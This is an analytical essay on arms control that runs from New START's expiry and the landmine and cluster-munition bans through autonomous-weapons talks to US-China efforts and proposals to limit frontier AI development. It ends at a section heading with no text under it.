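President Putin said in 2023 that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*. Two months earlier, Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian base for nuclear-capable bombers. The treaty's inspection rules had not changed, but the information an inspector might gather at such a base had become more dangerous to Russia. Putin may also have hoped that suspending the treaty would pressure Washington over Ukraine.

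The limits outlasted the inspections. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that in January 2025 the US State Department thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024 but was highly confident that there had been no large violation. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiating team, said the United States could monitor Russia's compliance with its own intelligence. But she warned the Senate that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could if both abandoned the limits.

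In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump called it a "good idea" but never formally replied. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, he called it "badly negotiated" and said it was "being grossly violated", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (2026). The claim of gross violation was fair about the inspections but greatly overstated what his own State Department had found about the limits.

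Washington had two other objections. Russia had many more short-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover, and China's arsenal was growing without any limit. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that a senior American official named both as priorities for future talks. China makes a two-sided limit harder even if Russia and the United States trust each other. If the United States insists on as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia insists on as many as the United States, no numbers can satisfy both unless China has none. The United States may not need to match their combined total, but the more warheads it wants for deterring China, the less attractive it will find equality with Russia.

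Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said on 11 February that his country would respect the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. But neither side now admits inspectors or receives regular data to check whether the other stays within the limits. NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, warns that this loss of information encourages each side to plan for the worst.

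By July, the United States had not announced an increase in its deployed warheads, but Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said the country had confirmed it was ready to load stored warheads and refit some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*). Negotiations on a new treaty had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

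On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits and, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), no timetable. China has more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, so an equal ceiling would restrain the two larger arsenals long before China's. Trump said on the morning of the summit that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped its build-up, and that he would find this hard to do. But Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it would negotiate.

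## Weapons bans that leave the strongest powers armed

The treaties on battleships and missiles limited the strongest powers, each of which had something to trade. Other treaties leave those powers armed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons while nearly every other state forgoes them. The treaties against landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which scatter many small explosives, exempt no member, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Diplomats have argued since 2014 about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The United States and Russia oppose binding rules on these weapons, so a ban would probably have to start without them.

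### What non-nuclear states got in return

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. That covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which promise not to help anyone else get the bomb. All other members promise not to acquire it, and they admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check that nobody diverts material from power stations and laboratories. About 190 states belong. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

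The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers states two things in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. They may develop civil nuclear power, which other members should help them do, and the nuclear powers must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. Many states gained more from their neighbours' restraint than from either of these terms. A government that would rather live without the bomb, as long as its neighbour does too, is in a stag hunt, and inspections give it the assurance it needs that its neighbour is complying.

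The treaty commits no country to defend another. American allies such as West Germany and Japan got that commitment from their alliances, which also gave the United States a way to pressure them. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. The United States, which had tens of thousands of troops in the country, threatened to withhold credit for a civil reactor and warned that the alliance itself was at risk. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976.

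Civil nuclear technology was riskier to offer. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to begin weapons programmes.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some of the credit, but the states most willing to sign it were those that didn't want a bomb, so they might have gone without one anyway. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) tries to correct for this and still finds that members were much less likely to pursue the bomb. The correction depends on an estimate of what each government wanted before it joined, which is hard to know.

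### Sweden, South Africa and Ukraine

| Country | What it gave up | The threat it faced | What it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | A research programme, around 1970 | The Soviet Union, as strong as ever | American reactor technology and fuel, but no formal guarantee |
| South Africa | Six finished bombs, by 1991 | Soviet-backed forces in Angola, which were leaving | A way out of isolation, along with the end of apartheid |
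| Ukraine | About 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads, by 1996 | Russia | Reactor fuel, aid and written assurances |

In the 1950s Swedish commanders wanted about a hundred small nuclear weapons to break up a Soviet landing. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's organisation campaigned against the bomb. Prime Minister Tage Erlander kept postponing the decision while research continued. Meanwhile, the United States offered reactor technology and fuel on condition that Sweden used them only for peaceful purposes, which made an independent Swedish supply of plutonium look expensive. The armed forces also began to see that bombs would take money from aircraft. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Although the country was neutral, its planners expected the United States to intervene if the Soviet Union attacked. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Sweden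 decided it could no longer rely on such an expectation, and it joined NATO in 2024.

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. Its government had feared an attack by Soviet-backed forces, including the Cuban troops in Angola. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw those troops, and President F. W. de Klerk ended the bomb programme soon after taking office in 1989. He wanted to end the country's international isolation, and he may also have wanted to keep the bombs from a future government led by the African National Congress. He told parliament about the bombs only in 1993, after South Africa had dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

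Ukraine inherited its nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Under a deal of January 1994, Ukraine sent the warheads to Russia in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations, and the United States helped pay for the dismantling. In Budapest that December, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. The Americans insisted on the word "assurances" because a guarantee might have obliged them to fight.

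Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and imposed sanctions but did not send troops. Jervis's warning that leaders cannot bind their successors applies here, since Vladimir Putin broke a promise that Boris Yeltsin had signed. Another weakness of the Budapest arrangement was that Ukraine's safety depended partly on a promise from the country it most feared. By contrast, Sweden didn't depend on a Soviet promise, and South Africa's enemies were already withdrawing.

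It is much less clear whether keeping the warheads would have saved Ukraine. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993) that Russia would one day threaten Ukraine and that no Western promise would stop it, and later events supported his prediction. But Ukraine would have needed time to replace the Russian controls and money to maintain ageing warheads, during an economic collapse and with both Washington and Moscow against it. Keeping a usable arsenal might also have provoked a crisis with Russia.

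Other governments will probably care more about the outcome than about these details. They also saw Libya give up its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew its ruler. In October 2024 President Zelensky said that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or NATO membership, and that it was choosing NATO. A state that gives up a weapon today has good reason to put little trust in written assurances and to ask for an alliance, preferably with foreign troops on its soil. The bargain is still possible, but the stronger side has to offer more.

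### How the Ottawa process avoided a veto

Landmines keep killing people for decades after a war. In 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and groups that treated the wounded or cleared mines, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, with Jody Williams as its coordinator. The campaign first worked through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that banned blinding lasers in 1995. But its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. In May 1996 they agreed only to restrict landmines, and still allowed many that could be detected or would disarm themselves.

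That October, Canada invited sympathetic governments to a meeting in Ottawa. Each government decided for itself whether it supported a ban, so opponents had little reason to attend. On the last day the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, without warning even his allies, invited everyone to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria wrote a draft, and the final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote.

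The United States asked for an exception for Korea, another for mines that protect anti-tank mines, and a nine-year delay. In the older forum, it could have blocked the treaty until it got them, but the Oslo rules let the other states go ahead without it, and they did. In December, 122 states signed a treaty that bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields.

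The campaign also attacked the military case for mines. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts which found that anti-personnel mines had seldom made much difference to the outcome. Dozens of serving and retired officers endorsed the study. This made it easier for defence ministries to accept a ban.

Norway used the same method for cluster munitions after talks in the consensus forum stalled in 2006. Governments adopted the resulting treaty in Dublin in 2008. It let members keep fighting alongside allies that had not joined, which mattered to the United States' NATO partners.

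### Why states followed one another

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink offered an explanation for such rushes in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). A norm, meaning a shared standard of proper behaviour, begins with a few committed people who persuade some governments. Once enough governments have accepted it, the rest follow in what they called a norm cascade. The late joiners want to look legitimate, fit in with states they identify with, or avoid embarrassment, so they need not be persuaded of the norm itself. If the norm survives long enough, officials stop thinking of the forbidden act as an option.

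Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at about a third of all states, and noted that some 60 governments supported the landmine ban by May 1997, just before many more joined. The figure is a rule of thumb from a few cases, and Axworthy's deadline could also explain some of the later support. Finnemore and Sikkink added that the supporters must include the states whose absence would defeat the ban's purpose. For landmines, these included producers and exporters such as Italy, which joined.

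A cascade, and the point where it stops, can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a state that joins a ban gains approval worth 10 times the share of states already inside, and gives up whatever the weapon is worth to its army. A state that values mines at 1 will join once a tenth of the others have, and one that values them at 3 will join once three-tenths have. A state that values them at 15 will never join, because approval can't be worth more than 10. With four-fifths of states inside, approval is worth 8, so a member whose valuation rises from 5 to 9 will leave, even if no other state has changed its mind.

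By the same arithmetic, a treaty might influence a non-member. If other states disapprove when the non-member uses the weapon, it will use it only where the weapon's value outweighs their disapproval.

### What the bans changed

Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. More than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines. When the recent withdrawals began, about a dozen still produced them or reserved the right to. Legal trade in the mines between states nearly disappeared. Members of the cluster munition treaty have destroyed all the stocks they declared, which contained about 179 million small explosives.

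The landmine ban's effect on casualties is harder to judge. In the 1990s campaigners often used an estimate of 26,000 victims a year, but there was no reliable count. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual survey, recorded about 3,500 people killed or injured in 2013 by mines and other explosives left behind by war. By 2024 the figure was back above 6,000. Nearly half of those casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which had not joined the treaty, and many of the mines were home-made devices laid by armed groups that the treaty does not bind. The ban probably reduced the supply of factory-made mines and brought in money for clearance, but it could not prevent new wars.

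The United States is the best case for the claim that a ban can influence a power that rejects it. It used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991, stopped making them in 1997, and in 2014 limited their future use to Korea. Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the landmine norm changed the conduct of non-members. But Congress had stopped American exports in 1992, five years before the Mine Ban Treaty, and the United States had other ways to do most of what mines did. Each later president also changed the policy. Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020, Joe Biden restored it in 2022, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to lift it again.

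Even under Biden, the United States became less restrained when a partner was losing ground. It sent Ukraine cluster munitions in July 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in November 2024, although Ukraine belonged to the landmine treaty. Russia has shown less restraint, mining Ukraine on a vast scale since 2022 and using cluster munitions from the start of the invasion. India and Pakistan, also outside the landmine treaty, laid mines along their border when they came close to war in 2001 and 2002.

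### Leaving when the threat rises

Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Five states then left the landmine treaty, all of them members of NATO that border Russia:

| Country | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 |

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their troops needed more freedom in choosing weapons. Finland, which shares a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, had joined the treaty in 2012 and then destroyed more than a million mines. Its president, Alexander Stubb, pointed out that Russia had never joined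 and used mines ruthlessly. The Finnish parliament approved withdrawal by a large majority.

The war had also changed officers' opinion of the weapon. Deep Russian minefields helped stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. Much of that effect came from anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows, but anti-personnel mines make clearing a path through them more dangerous. The Red Cross's 1996 conclusion was therefore less convincing to a small army that expected a large one to attack by land. In the invented numbers above, the weapon's value to these states had risen from 5 to 9.

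Norway also borders Russia, and in 2025 it decided to stay in the mine ban treaty. Its border is much shorter, and it had hosted the Oslo negotiations and argued for years that the stigma on mines was worth protecting. So a greater threat doesn't by itself determine whether a country leaves, but none of the five that left could expect Russia to show restraint in return. Under New START, by contrast, each side gave up warheads because the other did.

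The treaty's terms may have hastened the departures. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, unless the state is then in an armed conflict, in which case it takes effect when the conflict ends. The drafters wanted the ban to hold in war, when it matters most. But this means a government that fears an invasion has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave, so in July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension.

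The five withdrawals removed only about 3 percent of the members, and most of the remaining members have no such neighbour. The greater loss is that countries able to make mines again, such as Finland and Poland, began planning to do so.

### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Many countries support rules on autonomous weapons, but fewer have backed binding ones. On 29 October 2026 a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution that called for negotiations on an "instrument" but did not say it must be binding. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer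 robots*, 2026). During the November conference it counted 98 in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons at mid-point*), probably because many of the 130 do not belong to the convention where the talks take place.

Even 98 states should be enough to start a cascade by Finnemore and Sikkink's rule of thumb, but the states that make and use the weapons are not among the supporters.

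The United States voted for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but turned against such resolutions in 2025. It argues that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and it prefers guidelines. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that Russia, India and Turkey support this position. China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. But its definition covers only weapons that, among other things, a human cannot stop once launched. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could accept a ban on those terms and give up almost nothing.

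The American argument has some force, since a machine that can't tell a soldier from a child is already unlawful to use in a town. But existing law does not settle how much a commander must know about what a weapon will attack and when. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wants a narrower ban than one on all autonomous weapons. It would cover those that target people and any whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

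An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has been working on a text on lethal autonomous weapons since 2017. In 2023 the convention's members asked the group to draft the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to a conference in November 2026. In early September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States had formally asked at least six governments to support its position on the draft.

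Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 to produce a protocol, the convention's term for binding rules on one kind of weapon (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). The Peruvian ambassador preparing the negotiations allowed an extra year. The United States proposed spending five years discussing optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), and Russia held up the conference on its first day by objecting to the agenda.

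What happened next is a good illustration of the veto at work. Løvold followed the wording in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026):

| When | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| October | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate", with both versions in brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to restate existing law |
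| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
| The final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia refused the word "negotiate" in any form, according to Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Other reports agree on the result: states have until 2028 to work out an accord that may or may not be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

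The majority made almost all the concessions because it wanted an agreement and Russia could do without one. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had warned that states could not leave "with empty hands". That wish is understandable, but an opponent with a veto can exploit it. Some campaigners now want to repeat the Ottawa method and negotiate outside the convention (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026). They could probably have a treaty within two years, but it is unclear whether it would restrain the United States, Russia or China.

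### Would a ban restrain the powers that reject it?

Landmines were a favourable case for a ban without the strongest powers, partly because an army that gave up anti-personnel mines in the 1990s lost little, by the estimates of the time. Autonomy, by contrast, is becoming more valuable. In Ukraine, each side jams the radio link between the other's drones and their operators, and a drone that can finish its attack without the link keeps working. An army that required an operator's approval for every strike would lose some of those attacks. In the cascade example, disapproval would have to outweigh a much larger military advantage.

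Outsiders would also find violations harder to see. A deminer who digs up a mine can often tell who made it, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. A state could therefore deny that it had used a banned weapon, whether or not it had joined the treaty, and disapproval works only if other governments can tell whom to disapprove of.

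A ban can also restrain countries that haven't joined it by limiting where they can buy weapons. After Italy and other exporters joined the landmine treaty, armies without a domestic mine industry had fewer places to buy mines. Drone supply would probably be harder to restrict, because the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Turkey make their own drones and smaller buyers can assemble them from commercial parts. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, told NPR that, unlike nuclear weapons, they are easy to buy or even build.

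Her point also rules out a bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the leading powers would keep autonomous weapons and everyone else would give them up. Drones require no material like the enriched uranium or plutonium in nuclear bombs, which few plants can make and inspectors can measure. The leading powers would also have little to offer in return, because civil drone technology is already on sale and, after the invasion of Ukraine, a security assurance would have to come with troops. Turkey and Ukraine would have no reason to accept, since drones are among their most useful weapons.

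The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has already tested a ban without the powers that own the weapons. In July 2017, 122 states adopted it, again by vote and over the objections of the nuclear powers, and it took effect in 2021. Its supporters expect stigma to build slowly. But nuclear-armed states consider the weapons vital, and after five years none has joined the treaty or cut its arsenal because of it.

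Autonomous weapons vary more in value than nuclear weapons do, so a narrower ban might work better than a general one. Machines that hunt individual people in a city are less useful to a large army than drones that attack tanks or shoot down missiles, and they frighten the public more. Türk's proposal to prohibit weapons that target people would require the United States to give up less than a general ban would. The American military could also comply without signing a treaty, much as it stopped laying mines outside Korea without joining the mine ban treaty. But the prohibition would also cover drones that target infantry, and a state that expects Russian soldiers to cross its border will want those. Finland and Poland have just left the mine ban treaty for much the same reason.

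## The United States and China on limits to AI

Nearly every company able to train a frontier AI model is American or Chinese. A limit that both governments accepted would therefore avoid the main weakness of the landmine treaty, which the strongest armies never joined. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed to slow AI development. According to the United States, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

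### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments gave up little by making this promise, because neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a computer. They also set up no way to check that the promise was kept.

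The Trump administration took up the subject with China in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported talks on AI during trade consultations just before Xi's state visit to Washington. After the visit, both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments described these meetings differently:

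| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for SI incidents | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No major military operation without a human involved | Xi called for joint work on AI risks and for human control |

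The September wording comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both statements. The White House announced that China had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but the Chinese statement kept "AI". More seriously, nobody has explained which incidents would call for a warning or what the warning would contain, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A hotline also depends on both sides answering, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The September summit did produce a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

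It is unclear whether the AI session planned for November took place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November on a speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was established and the channel was still being set up, but did not mention a session. If the two sides met later that month, they have published no known result.

Bessent also described the military agreement, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said they had agreed AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The second promise is much narrower. Neither defines "involved", which could describe an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute. China's foreign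 ministry recorded Xi's general call for human control but described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

### What each side wants

In Shenzhen, Trump opposed any global regulation that might control or stifle AI. On 8 September, Bessent had given a different reason for refusing to slow down: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A government that goes ahead only because it expects its rival to do the same is in a stag hunt, and a Chinese commitment it could verify might persuade it to slow down. But in November Bessent argued that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, which is a reason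 to go ahead even if China holds back. American voters may be more willing to slow down than their government. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

China has called its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) discusses two conditions that China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published before the September talks. First, the two countries should separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". Second, the United States should prove, with third-party audits, that any rules also bind its own companies.

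The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, considers the second condition mostly met. Several American states are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. Washington had also taken Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, while placing no such limits on Chinese models that anyone can download. The think tank's assessment is generous, since the audits are more than a year away and the administration keeps its rules for releasing models secret. The first condition is harder to meet because the two governments disagree about the purpose of American limits on chip sales, which Washington treats as a security measure and Beijing as competition.

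Dodge and Hochberg think China wants an agreement only because it is behind and intends to cheat. The Center for American Progress offers fear as another motive, since out-of-control AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and the party probably thinks an American company is the most likely to lose control. A country that is behind can have both motives. They would be easier to tell apart if China accepted a limit that burdened its own companies, such as tests that a model must pass before its maker offers it for download.

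### Do chip controls help or hinder an agreement?

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Renting had been an obvious way round the older rules. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents that found at least eleven organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. The best Nvidia chip that China may still buy, under licence, is the H200, which Bessent called second-tier.

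Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China while "holding the line on export controls". The controls could make an agreement easier to reach by lengthening the American lead. A longer lead lets American companies slow down for longer before anyone overtakes them. It also gives each side more time to respond to cheating, so a pause like the one Gan describes would last longer if the follower could buy fewer chips.

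The controls also push China to make its own chips. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* finds that American restrictions led Chinese companies to invest in substitutes at an unprecedented pace and united groups that had been less committed to self-reliance. Bessent noted that China was ordering few H200s while it built its own supply chain, though he thought it was probably many years behind. This shift affects inspection as well as the race, because Nvidia's records can help to establish how many of its chips have gone to China but contain nothing about chips that Chinese companies design and make.

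Export controls on China have a precedent in CoCom, the committee through which Western allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) uses CoCom's history to question whether the controls on China are as powerful as their supporters claim. China is a far bigger customer for Western companies than the Soviet Union was, so these companies lose more by obeying the controls.

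Mistrust over chips has not prevented modest agreements, since the September and November meetings both took place while the chip controls were in force. That mistrust would matter more in a deal that froze both countries' AI at existing levels, because China would be agreeing to stay behind. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their islands near Japan. The United States could offer China something similar by selling better chips to data centres that admit inspectors, but it would have to relax the controls to do so. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief among American policymakers that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins. A government that believes this will not sell China the chips, whatever China offers in return.

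The controls therefore help protect a lead while American companies slow down on their own, but they will hinder a deeper agreement unless the US government is willing to relax some of them in exchange for inspection.

### Amodei's ladder of agreements

The third step of Amodei's September plan, coordination with authoritarian governments, has four levels. 凤凰网's *Dario提全球AI限速三步计划！奥特曼马斯克第一时间支持* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, lists them. The last two columns of the table give the main reasons each level is harder than the one before.

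| Level | What both countries would do | What each would give up | What each would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Almost nothing | Whether anyone is secretly doing it |
| 2 | Test frontier models for cyber and biological dangers before release | Some weeks before each release | Whether the tests were honest and covered the model that went on sale |
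| 3 | Limit how fast AI can improve AI | Part of the gain from using its best models in research | What companies do inside their own laboratories |
| 4 | Slow down sharply, or pause training for a time | Most of the advantage of being ahead | All large-scale computing in the other country |

The United States and China already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, so a ban on using AI to make such weapons would add little unless it also required companies to build safeguards into their models. That requirement would be awkward for China because its companies offer many of their models for download, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. Testing before release also matters more for downloadable models because their makers cannot recall them. Once a model is released, the other country can run its own tests and compare the results.

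A limit on self-improvement has no such moment of release. Anthropic has adopted a version of this limit. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose each model needs 90 days to help produce its successor. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and slow progress by about 13 percent, while a 90-day wait would cut the pace in half. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could keep working during the wait.

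Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. These steps give American negotiators an example of a company limiting itself, which CCTV's second condition requires. Evaluators inside Anthropic could confirm that it waits the full 14 days. An American official could not confirm this about a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou without entering it, and a rival that skipped the wait would gain an advantage with every cycle.

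Amodei thought the third level was at the edge of what might be possible and had little hope for the fourth in the near term. Both judgements seem right for now, since the two governments have not yet agreed on anything as demanding as the second.

### Three larger proposals

The most restrictive plan is a draft treaty from November 2025 for a halt led by the United States and China. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Existing models could stay in use. Owners of more than 16 top-end chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The treaty would also ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build, and would last until someone could show how to build it safely.

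The treaty's drafters concede that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the treaty might help authoritarian governments. Dodge and Hochberg think the decisive problem is that American law would make American companies comply while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. Supporters of a halt can reply that the treaty relies on tracking chips, not on trusting China, and that they would introduce it in stages. That reply depends on how well the tracking works. It also assumes that a race would probably end in catastrophe, because otherwise the sacrifice would be far too large.

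*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of restraint that requires no agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is the executive who had told Trump that America must win the AI war. They argue that a state seeking sole control of superintelligence should expect rivals to sabotage its efforts, first by spying and cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, by bombing its data centres. Each side would then hold back for fear of the other, as with nuclear weapons. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

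Nuclear deterrence depends on an event nobody can miss, such as a missile launch. An AI project has no equivalent, so a rival might attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late, especially if AI was speeding up the research. A strike on a data centre could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and his co-authors would reduce the danger by having states announce in advance what would provoke them and by building data centres far from cities. They can also point out that a threat can deter without being certain to succeed. This is persuasive for a project that fills a visible site the size of a town, but much less so for one that needs few chips. To avoid mistakes, the two countries would in any case have to tell each other what they were building, which is much of what an agreement would require.

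Britain has made the least demanding proposal. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues against Amodei's plan to begin with democratic countries, on the grounds that a closed group will struggle to achieve verification or legitimacy. The G20 avoids this problem because the United States and China are both members.

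But the G20 works by consensus and Trump opposes global rules, so a text he would sign might do nothing to slow companies. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain would be asking others for checks it does not yet require at home. In the compact's favour, Xi and Bessent both already speak of human control, and countries that report incidents and allow outside checks would gain practice that any stricter agreement needs. The compact is the most likely of the three plans to be signed, mainly because it would require so little of the signatories.

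### How each side could check

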